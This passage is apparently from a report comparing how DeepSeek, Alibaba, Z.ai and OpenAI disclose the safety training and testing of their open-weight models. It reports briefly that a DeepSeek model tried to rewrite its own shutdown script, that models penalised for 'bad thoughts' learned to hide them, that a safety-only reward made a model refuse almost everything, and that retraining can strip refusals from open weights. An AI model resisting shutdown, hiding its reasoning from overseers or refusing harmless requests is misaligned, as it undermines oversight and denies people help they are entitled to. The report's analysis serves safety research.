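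Much of the rest is unsupported assertion. DeepSeek writes that it strictly complies with privacy and intellectual property law, screens out personal information as far as possible and tests data before using it, but it doesn't name the tests or give their results. Part of this text is older than V4. The card's description of public and licensed data matches, almost word for word, a passage that Stanford CRFM had already quoted in its assessment of DeepSeek, which gave the company a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data.

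People who use V4 through DeepSeek's hosted service must follow its terms of service. For the downloadable weights, the card's entry on acceptable use lists only the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that doesn't prohibit harmful uses.

Someone who downloads V4's weights could easily miss the model card on DeepSeek's website, which directs readers to a different card on Hugging Face for the technical details of running the model. Hugging Face's launch post, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains the architecture and the agent training and directs readers to the technical report, but doesn't mention the card on DeepSeek's website or discuss safety. Missing that card matters little now because it contains so little about safety, but it would matter more if DeepSeek began to publish real safety results there.

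### Two publications in December 2026

DeepSeek's open release of 1 December was software for running models, so it came with no model report. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the company uses this code to serve V4.1 Flash, a newer version of the smaller model. The accompanying announcement again gave precise performance figures, which 叶 (2026) lists in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* as a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token, a speed of 138 tokens per second and revenue of 118 yuan per chip per hour. An expert interviewed by 崔 (2026) in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* said that some parts of the full online service, such as the system that balances load between copies of the model, are not yet fully public.

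The second publication, released on 3 December, is a 12-page summary of DeepSeek's policy on systemic risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It appeared about a week after the safety organisation Concordia AI described a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI.

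In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, then places it in one of three tiers. A model can therefore be in a high tier for cyberattacks and a low one for biology, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* gives these conditions for releasing weights:

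| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the model against DeepSeek's red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, record it internally and get the committee's approval |

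DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the weights separately, so a model that is safe enough to offer online may still not qualify for download. It also tests every candidate for open release without the hosted service's safeguards. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, links this rule to the fact that downloaded weights don't include those safeguards. The R1 supplement showed how much difference the safeguards make, so this is probably the most valuable rule in the policy.

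Press accounts of the policy don't mention testing for malicious fine-tuning, which is different from testing without the filters. The omission matters because DeepSeek assesses a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. 刘 explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive but isn't inclined to from one that does deceive. This distinction makes sense for a hosted model but is less reassuring for downloadable weights, because fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies with little compute and leave its abilities intact.

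The threshold for L2 also rises when a rival releases a stronger open-weight model, so a DeepSeek model that would have needed the committee's approval may drop to L1. Meta made the same argument for releasing Code World Model, and it is a decent one. But the least cautious developer can end up setting the threshold for everyone else.

The policy requires very little public disclosure. An L3 release requires traceable but internal written records, and according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own teams, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Accounts of the policy mention no commitment to publish a model's tier, its test results or the committee's reasons. If DeepSeek releases new weights, outsiders can presume that the model passed, but they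 can't tell how narrowly or on what evidence.

DeepSeek has reportedly evaluated its models for frontier risks without releasing the findings. The claim comes from a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources, which Chang and Hsiao cite in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*.

Under its policy, DeepSeek will evaluate what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Even full publication under the policy would help only with the comparison grid's rows on testing and outcomes, and would not reveal which prompts DeepSeek used for refusal training or who labelled the answers.

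### The grid for R1 and V4

The *Nature* column covers everything DeepSeek had published on R1 by September 2025, including the preprint. The hosted service's filter, like a guard model, gets no credit.

| Question | R1 safety, preprint | R1 safety, *Nature* | V4 capability | V4 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour aimed at | Stated | Stated: guidelines unpublished | Described: specialist fields, reasoning modes | Not mentioned |
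| Prompts and their number | Not mentioned | Described: 106,000 for the reward model, 12,000 for reinforcement learning | Stated: no totals | Not mentioned |
| Who wrote or labelled the answers | Not mentioned | Stated: model-written, labelled safe or unsafe | Stated: research team, some user input | Not mentioned |
| Method and stage | Described: last stage, reasoning included | Described: timing added | Described: specialists, then distillation | Not mentioned |
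| Reward | Stated | Described: separate safety reward model | Described: automatic checks, rubrics | Not mentioned |
| Adversarial testing | Not mentioned | Described: jailbreaks, 50 languages | Described: hard prompts, weaknesses found by staff | Not mentioned |
| Results with and without the training | Stated: effect on one factual test | Described: detailed final scores, few baselines | Described: detailed final scores, some base-model scores | Not mentioned |

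V4 is a much clearer case of selective disclosure than Llama 4, for which Meta disclosed less about both capability and safety. DeepSeek explained V4's capability training reasonably well and its results in great detail, but disclosed nothing about safety, a few months after *Nature* had published DeepSeek's fuller account of R1.

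## Qwen, Kimi and GLM: what three Chinese developers report

Like DeepSeek, the Chinese developers Alibaba and Z.ai write far more about their models' skills than about safety. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) makes the GLM models with Tsinghua University. Both explain in detail how they trained their models to reason and use tools. Alibaba's main report on Qwen3 does not explain how the company trained the model to refuse requests, although Alibaba later documented a safety filter and a safety experiment on one small model. Z.ai published safety scores for GLM-4.5 and a rival model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, but wrote very little about GLM-4.5's safety training.

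### Four stages of training for Qwen3

Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) divides post-training of the largest models into four stages.

For the first stage, Alibaba collected problems in mathematics, coding, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of tests. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, removed questions that were hard to check and questions it could answer without working through them. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several solutions to each remaining question, and people checked its solutions to questions it kept getting wrong. Alibaba lists six reasons for discarding a solution, including guesswork, heavy repetition and a summary that doesn't match the reasoning. Alibaba kept this stage small to teach the model the habit of reasoning while leaving most of the improvement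 to reinforcement learning.

The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Alibaba chose 3,995 problems that were new to the model, hard but learnable, and spread over many topics. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

In the third stage, Alibaba fine-tuned the model to answer with or without visible reasoning. The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with three types of reward. Fixed rules checked things like format. When there was a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the model's answer with it. For open-ended requests, Alibaba used a reward model trained on human preferences.

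Alibaba trained the smaller models mostly by distillation from the two largest, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. In a comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model, distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning took 17,920, and the distilled version scored higher on every test Alibaba reported.

Alibaba also measured Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. The model's score on an in-house test of tool use rose from 63.3 to 70.4 and then to 85.5, while its AIME 2024 score fell from 83.8 to 81.4. Alibaba wrote that it had accepted this loss in exchange for a more versatile model. A similar table for refusals would answer the last question in the comparison grid.

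### What the Qwen3 report says about safety

The Qwen3 report says that Alibaba labelled over 30 trillion tokens of pre-training text "across multiple dimensions such as educational value, fields, domains, and safety" and used the labels to filter and mix the data. The report doesn't define safety here or say how much text was removed. Casper and colleagues note that developers often leave out such amounts, which makes filters hard to compare. They also conclude from existing research that filtering out whole scientific fields can durably limit what a model knows, but that filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, doesn't give the same protection. The pre-training labels therefore probably explain little about when Qwen3 refuses.

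The report uses the word "alignment" often, but in a narrower sense than most safety research does. In the fourth stage, "preference alignment" covers helpfulness, engagement and style. The evaluation's "alignment tasks" measure instruction following, chat and writing. None of the five groups of post-training benchmarks tests how the model handles harmful requests.

Qwen3 may still have had safety training. The human preference data could have included harmful requests where annotators preferred a refusal, and the larger models could have passed refusals on to the smaller ones. Alibaba doesn't say whether either happened. The Apache 2.0 licence on the weights sets no rules on harmful use, and even a strict usage policy would only set out what people may do with the model, without showing how Alibaba trained it.

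### A filter with 1.19 million examples

Later in 2025, Alibaba wrote about safety at length in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Qwen3Guard is a guard model that labels prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. It comes in three sizes, and one variant checks an answer token by token as the main model writes it.

Alibaba published its labeling policy. It defines eight categories of harm, including violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright, and a ninth for prompts that try to jailbreak a model. The category for politically sensitive topics covers deliberately false information about government actions, historical events or public figures.

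The guard model's training set has more than 1.19 million examples, about 27% in Chinese and 22% in English. Alibaba wrote seed prompts for each category and used language models to generate more. It paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Alibaba's assistant models rarely produced unsafe answers, so it took unsafe answers from base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. On a human-labelled sample, the voting reached an F1 score above 0.9 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged.

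Few examples in Qwen3Guard's training data had the "controversial" label, so Alibaba used a special procedure to assign it. Alibaba split the data in half, trained a strict guard and a loose guard on one half, and had them label the other. It marked an example as controversial when the two guards disagreed, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Users can treat controversial content as either safe or unsafe.

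The description of this procedure seems to contain a mistake. Alibaba first writes that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive, then that the strict guard was the one trained on extra safe examples. Another team would have to find out which statement is right. Readers can spot the contradiction only because Alibaba described the procedure in such detail.

### Why the filter does not explain the main model

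Alibaba made Qwen3Guard by fine-tuning finished Qwen3 models, so it cannot have used the guard to train them. Alibaba might have used an earlier classifier, but the main report doesn't mention one.

A guard model also has a different job from an assistant, because it only has to sort text into categories and doesn't have to write a reply. If Qwen3Guard marks a message about self-harm as unsafe, the label doesn't determine whether Qwen3 should refuse, offer a helpline or talk through the problem. Mu and colleagues showed that those choices make up much of a behaviour policy.

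Readers also can't assume that Qwen3 follows Qwen3Guard's policy. Policies vary greatly between guards. On Alibaba's own Chinese test of politically sensitive prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 88.6 out of 100 in strict mode, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8. Meta never trained its guard to apply Alibaba's definition, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean the guard worked badly. Qwen3's policy could fall anywhere between those of the two guards, and the "controversial" category makes it even harder to guess where.

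The guard report explains the use of base models by saying that "safety-aligned Instruct models" rarely give unsafe output. Alibaba evidently regards its main assistant models as having some safety training, but the report doesn't describe that training.

### A safety experiment on a small Qwen3

The most useful part of the guard report on safety post-training is about two pages long. It describes how Alibaba used Qwen3Guard to give extra safety training to Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller Qwen3 models, to produce Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

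The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B generated eight answers to each prompt, and Alibaba dropped prompts for which all eight were safe or all eight unsafe. The training algorithm, which is related to GRPO, learns from differences within a group of answers, so the model would have learned nothing from those prompts. That left about 6,700 examples for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with reasoning.

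Alibaba tried two rewards. The first gave 1 point if both the reasoning and the final answer were safe, and 0 otherwise. The second also used h, a helpfulness score from a separate reward model:

- unsafe reasoning or answer: the lower of −10 and h
- refusal: the lower of −5 and h
- any other answer: h

An answer with a helpfulness score of 2 earns −10 if it is unsafe, −5 if it is a refusal and 2 if it is neither. All the training prompts came from WildJailbreak's harmful categories, so this reward penalises the model for refusing even a harmful request, though less than for fulfilling it. The best strategy is to reply safely without refusing, perhaps by explaining a danger or suggesting a legal alternative. Readers can therefore infer much of the behaviour policy from the formula alone.

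The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. To make sure the model hadn't simply learned to please Qwen3Guard, Alibaba used two other models as judges: a large Qwen3 model and WildGuard, an independent guard. These are the results for direct answers:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
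| Trained with the safety-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Trained with the combined reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

With the safety-only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything. The combined reward worked much better, although the judges' safety scores for the resulting model differ by more than 11 points. It also lowered the model's score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, from 55.9 to 51.2 when the model reasoned before answering. Alibaba's summary does not mention this drop.

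The table's first row is also the best evidence here about a standard Qwen3 model. Qwen3-4B gave a safe answer only about half to two-thirds of the time, depending on the judge, on prompts that were in many cases designed to get around a model's training. That figure may not hold for the 235-billion-parameter model, because Qwen3-4B was trained by distillation, which might have transferred its teacher models' capabilities more fully than their safety behavior.

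The grid for Alibaba gives SafeRL its own column, because this is a separate model that most users of Qwen3 don't run:

| Question | Qwen3 capability | Qwen3 safety | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour aimed at | Described: skills and more than 20 task types | Not mentioned | Described: safe and helpful, with few refusals |
| Prompts and their number | Described: 3,995 reasoning problems, other totals missing | Not mentioned | Enough to repeat: public collection, filter and totals |
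| Who wrote or labelled the answers | Described: named models, some human checks | Not mentioned | Enough to repeat: the model's own answers, labelled by Qwen3Guard |
| Method and stage | Described: four stages, then distillation | Not mentioned | Described: named algorithm, after normal training |
| Reward | Described: rules, reference answers, preferences | Not mentioned | Enough to repeat: formula and named scoring models |
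| Adversarial testing | Described: false premises, mode switching | Not mentioned | Described: 2,000 harmful prompts |
| Results with and without the training | Described: scores after separate stages | Not mentioned | Enough to repeat: test set, judges, scores before and after |

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL has better safety grades than any of the Meta or DeepSeek models. But Alibaba built it to demonstrate what its guard model could do, and the experiment doesn't show that the company trained its other models the same way.

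### How Z.ai trained GLM-4.5

GLM-4.5, released in the summer of 2025, has 355 billion parameters. According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), Z.ai trained three expert models, for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. These models then generated answers to millions of prompts, and Z.ai fine-tuned one model on the answers that passed its checks. DeepSeek later merged its expert models for V4 by on-policy distillation instead.

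Z.ai reports many small experiments. When it removed the half of the prompts that produced the shortest answers, results in mathematics and science improved by 2% to 4%. In the second part of reasoning training, it used only very hard but solvable problems, which the model had failed eight times in a row but solved at least once in 512 attempts.

For agent tasks, Z.ai collected real software tools and used language models to simulate others. Models then generated tasks for the tools and attempted them, with another model simulating the user when a task needed conversation. Several judge models evaluated each attempt, and Z.ai kept only the successful attempts for fine-tuning.

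Z.ai then used reinforcement learning to train the model as an agent, mainly on web search and programming. For web search, it generated questions from graphs of linked facts, and people wrote others by taking facts from several web pages and hiding some details. For programming, it used real issues and code changes from GitHub, with tests that could be run automatically. The model received a reward for a correct final answer or working code. If it called a tool in the wrong format, the attempt ended with a reward of zero. Once progress slowed, Z.ai replaced the original fine-tuning examples with better ones written by the improved model, fine-tuned again and resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

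Z.ai used a separate training step for rare faults, such as mixing languages or repeating text, which often appear in fewer than 1% of answers. Ordinary prompts seldom trigger these faults, so Z.ai collected prompts that were likely to. The same approach would suit rare harmful answers, but Z.ai doesn't mention using it for them.

### A safety score without the safety training

Z.ai's account of GLM-4.5's training includes one brief reference to safety. During general reinforcement learning, annotators compared pairs of answers on several criteria, "such as instruction following, safety, and factual correctness", and Z.ai trained a reward model on their choices. This stage used about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories. Z.ai doesn't say how many of the prompts involved harmful requests, or what annotators should do when the safer answer was less helpful. Meta trained two reward models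 for Llama 2 because safety and helpfulness can conflict.

The safety results take up more space. Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 and six other models on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Average of seven categories | Illegal activities | Offensiveness | Unfairness and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 77.4 |
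| Kimi K2 | 90.5 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 94.3 | 85.3 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 88.8 | 90.7 | 84.7 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 77.7 | 73.7 |

Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-4.5 had room for improvement on bias. It also wrote that the model "performs well in preventing responses related to Illegal Activities", but SafetyBench can't establish this because it is a multiple-choice test, in which a model only has to recognise the right option. A model could correctly answer that phishing is illegal and still write a convincing phishing email when asked. A knowledgeable model with no refusal training might therefore do quite well on SafetyBench, whereas Qwen3-4B's results on WildJailbreak reflect what a model writes when someone tries to misuse it.

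Kimi K2, Moonshot's model with about a trillion parameters, tied for the highest average score among the seven models in Z.ai's safety tests. It scored best of the seven on offensiveness and worst on bias. Z.ai also tested K2's skills, including on 52 programming tasks, where 86.2% of its tool calls succeeded, compared with 90.6% of GLM-4.5's.

Z.ai could measure all this without knowing how Moonshot had trained K2, because a safety test needs only access to the model. K2 could have scored 90.5 whether it had learned from human annotators, from another model's refusals or mostly from its pre-training text. The score also doesn't measure how much Moonshot disclosed in its own report on K2. A tougher test, with jailbreaks and written answers, would give a better estimate of how often K2 fails but still wouldn't show how it was trained.

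The distinction matters to a company that plans to fine-tune K2 on its own data, because the company needs to know where the model's refusals came from to judge which ones might disappear.

The same will apply to Moonshot's later models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that performs close to the frontier and that Moonshot planned to release as open weights.

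Z.ai's grid for GLM-4.5 reflects the difference between scores and training:

| Question | GLM-4.5 capability | GLM-4.5 safety |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour aimed at | Described: reasoning, coding, agent work, chat | Stated: one criterion among several |
| Prompts and their number | Described: sources, filters, approximate totals | Not mentioned |
| Who wrote or labelled the answers | Described: expert models, judges, annotators | Stated: annotators |
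| Method and stage | Described: experts, then one combined model | Described: preference labels during general reinforcement learning |
| Reward | Described: tests, exact matches, preferences | Stated: part of a general preference score |
| Adversarial testing | Described: prompts chosen to trigger faults | Not mentioned |
| Results with and without the training | Described: experiments on a smaller model | Described: seven category scores, no baseline |

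The last safety grade is generous because, although Z.ai gives detailed final scores, as DeepSeek did for R1, it used a much weaker test and reports no score from before the safety training.

### More on agents and less on safety in 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, in February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) discloses even more about capability training than its predecessor. For reasoning, Z.ai gives settings such as the number of answers per group (32) and says it looked for problems that its previous model rarely solved but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro could solve. For programming, it built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software projects in nine programming languages.

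Z.ai's report is similarly thorough about search questions. The company built a graph of facts from more than two million web pages and used it to generate questions that required several linked facts. It threw out any question that a model without search tools answered correctly at least once in eight tries, then any that a simple search agent could solve in a few steps. Another agent checked the remaining answers against the evidence.

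The corresponding account of post-training does not mention safety, which Z.ai had named as a criterion for GLM-4.5's annotators. Z.ai sorts its fine-tuning data into general chat, reasoning, and coding and agent work, with no category for harmful requests. The general reinforcement learning stage has three aims: basic correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on specific tasks. Z.ai's list of correctness errors includes ignored instructions, false statements and clumsy language. The report refers to "human-style alignment", but this means writing that sounds less like a machine, which Z.ai encouraged with examples by skilled human writers.

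Training a model on one skill after another can erode what it learned earlier, so in the final training stage Z.ai used saved versions of GLM-5 from previous stages as teachers for on-policy distillation.

This stage could therefore restore refusals that long training on agent tasks had weakened. It would do so reliably only if the prompts included harmful requests and the teacher handled them well. Z.ai writes that it drew the prompts from the teachers' reinforcement learning data, but doesn't say whether any were harmful.

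The grid's first five questions cover how a developer trained its model. For GLM-5's post-training, the answers are "described" for capability and "not mentioned" for safety. GLM-5's report discloses less about safety than GLM-4.5's, but the drop is small because the earlier report disclosed so little. The gap between capability and safety disclosure still grew, because Z.ai added much more about agents over the same period.

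Alibaba and Z.ai have since built newer models. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) covers the structure of a later Qwen model, which is separate from how the model learned to respond to harmful requests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a competing model family, reports that the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 came first among the open-weight models on five agent benchmarks.

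## OpenAI's gpt-oss: detailed safety tests, little on training

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all wrote much more about their models' skills than about safety. OpenAI did almost the reverse with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models released in August 2025. It disclosed little about how it trained the models for either skills or safety, but it published pages of safety test results. It also published a study in which its researchers retrained the larger model for harmful uses to see how dangerous it could become.

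### Precise about the architecture, vague about the data

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the models' structure exactly. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers. Each layer has 128 "experts", or small sub-networks, but only four of them process any one token, so the model uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token. OpenAI also reports that its training took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. Engineers could have worked out most of these details from the downloaded files, but not the training time.

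OpenAI barely describes gpt-oss's training data. The model card says the pre-training data was "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. For post-training, OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind o3, one of its closed models, on problems "from coding, math, science, and more". It doesn't give the number of problems, their sources, the reward or the algorithm. The card doesn't explain o3's training either, so the comparison is not much help.

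OpenAI is clearer about the skills it aimed for. The models learned to reason at three levels of effort, browse the web, run Python code and call functions that a developer defines. OpenAI reports scores for each level of effort, but none from before post-training. On AIME 2025 without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at low effort and 92.5% at high effort.

### Refusals and the order of authority

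OpenAI started its safety work on gpt-oss with the pre-training text, reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge. It also roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in the companion study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

In post-training, OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse a wide range of requests and resist jailbreaks. The card names the method in one sentence and cites a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. In that paper, a model learns the text of the safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. Training starts with filtered examples, followed by reinforcement learning with a grader that has access to the rules. The paper gives readers a decent idea of the method, but not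 of how OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues refer to OpenAI's "latest safety algorithms and datasets", so some details may have changed since 2024. Neither gpt-oss document gives the number of safety examples or the text of the rules.

OpenAI describes its training on conflicting instructions in more detail than any other part of the safety training. A company hosting the model can write a system message, a developer building an app on it can add a developer message, and the user then types a request. OpenAI collected examples in which these messages conflict and trained the models to obey the system message first, then the developer message, then the user's request. For instance, if the system message forbids the phrase "access granted", the model should not produce it, however the user asks.

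OpenAI also explains why it put no direct training pressure on the models' written reasoning. Its earlier research had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. By contrast, DeepSeek's harmlessness reward for R1 covered the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that the gpt-oss models' reasoning can contain material that breaks its own policies, and says developers shouldn't show it to users unfiltered.

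### Scores against o4-mini

OpenAI's main safety test used conversations that resemble real use and often run over many turns. A grader model judged whether each answer was unsafe under OpenAI's policies. The table covers six of the eleven categories and gives the share of answers not judged unsafe. The comparison models, o4-mini and GPT-4o, are closed OpenAI models.

| Category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
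|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 57.3% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| Threatening harassment | 83.2% | 81.9% | 69.5% | 74.5% |
| Personal data | 88.8% | 92.1% | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 91.0% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 73.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 93.9% |

gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories, tied in one and lost in violent wrongdoing. OpenAI's commentary on that category mentions only the loss by the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The larger model still gave unsafe answers to about 31% of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing. On an older and easier set of prompts, it scored at least 96.7% in every category. OpenAI wrote that its recent models do so well on the older set that it no longer provides a useful signal.

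OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b against known jailbreaks with the StrongREJECT benchmark. The model scored between 97.9% and 99.3% depending on the topic, about level with o4-mini. It did worse than o4-mini at putting system messages ahead of user messages. When users tried to extract the system message, gpt-oss-120b protected it 83.2% of the time, compared with 99.3% for o4-mini. When users tried to make the model say a forbidden phrase, gpt-oss-120b scored 78.0% and o4-mini 91.7%. OpenAI concludes that developers who rely on a system message to block jailbreaks will get less protection from gpt-oss than from o4-mini.

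The card's main omission is a false refusal rate, which would measure how often gpt-oss refuses harmless requests. OpenAI's own researchers knew this problem well. Mu and colleagues had compared three models and found that the safest one also refused harmless requests most often. The strong capability scores show that gpt-oss doesn't refuse everything, but they don't measure how it responds to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

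### Why a refusal rate is not enough

All these safety scores apply to the model as OpenAI released it. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and OpenAI can't then withdraw access or add new protections. CFG, a European think tank, reports that hundreds of gpt-oss versions without the safeguards have appeared.

The danger from a harmful request depends on how often the model answers and how useful its answers are. Refusal training mainly reduces how often it answers, so a low rate of harmful answers could come from a model with little dangerous knowledge or from one that has a lot but refuses to provide it. The difference matters much more for open weights than for a hosted service, because an attacker can remove the refusals from open weights and keep the knowledge, while a company hosting a model can keep the refusals in place. The UK government's AI Security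 Institute (AISI) makes a similar point about audits, which is that sending prompts to an open model and reading the answers can't reveal what the model could do after someone modifies it.

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how refusals can make a capable model look harmless. The test asks for detailed written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

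### Retraining gpt-oss to find the worst case

Wallace and colleagues asked how capable gpt-oss-120b could become in biology and hacking if a skilled attacker retrained it, and whether it would then be more capable than other models people could already use. They trained one version to stop refusing, and it refused almost no unsafe prompts while largely keeping its general abilities. They also made versions with extra training in each field.

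OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This is a much more suitable assumption than Meta's for Code World Model, which was that the attacker was not an expert. OpenAI left out its third risk area, AI self-improvement, because it thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and that a little extra training wouldn't change this.

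For comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 trained not to refuse and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology results were as follows.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Worse | No clear difference |
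| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | Below | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | Below | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for that comparison.

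Retraining made little difference to gpt-oss-120b's hacking performance. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. After retraining, it still scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers traced most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early on promising approaches.

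OpenAI rates a model "High" risk in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. Since the retrained gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it too was below "High" in biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't advance them much.

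The comparison with other open models was, if anything, biased against gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain the other models or give them web browsers, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. That makes the second conclusion fairly convincing, but the comparison covers only one release at a time. The researchers warn that a series of small steps could take open models to "High" without any single release looking like a large jump. DeepSeek's later policy has the same weakness because it compares each new model with the strongest open-weight one.

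The study also found that one of OpenAI's own safeguards, halving some of the biology text in gpt-oss's training data, apparently did little. The researchers expected the closed o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in the same way, to do better on biology than gpt-oss once neither model refused, but the two performed about equally well. Removing such text altogether might do more. Few developers publish evidence that a safety measure may not have worked, and such a result is more useful to other developers than another high refusal score.

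### What reviewers recommended

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the study's methods before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked highly urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory methods, wrote a new test on unpublished methods, updated a virology test, and reported refusals separately from other failures.

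OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to drop the test on published laboratory methods from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said the test provided a signal that no other test did. The last was to estimate how much an attacker could gain by using an open model only for the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said closed models rarely refused its test questions, so the comparison wouldn't be very informative.

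METR (2025) published its own account in October. It had made 17 of the recommendations, and counted eight of them as implemented and one as partly addressed. OpenAI had limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

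OpenAI partly addressed the most important recommendation, which was METR's request for clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them, its reasoning for them or the procedure for setting them. Outsiders know the retrained model scored below o3 but can't check how close either came to those thresholds.

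Outside judgements differ. *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* gives the model about a 25% chance, and o3 about a 35% chance, of counting in retrospect as "High" for biological and related risks. If o3 was above the threshold, being weaker than o3 would no longer show that gpt-oss was below it.

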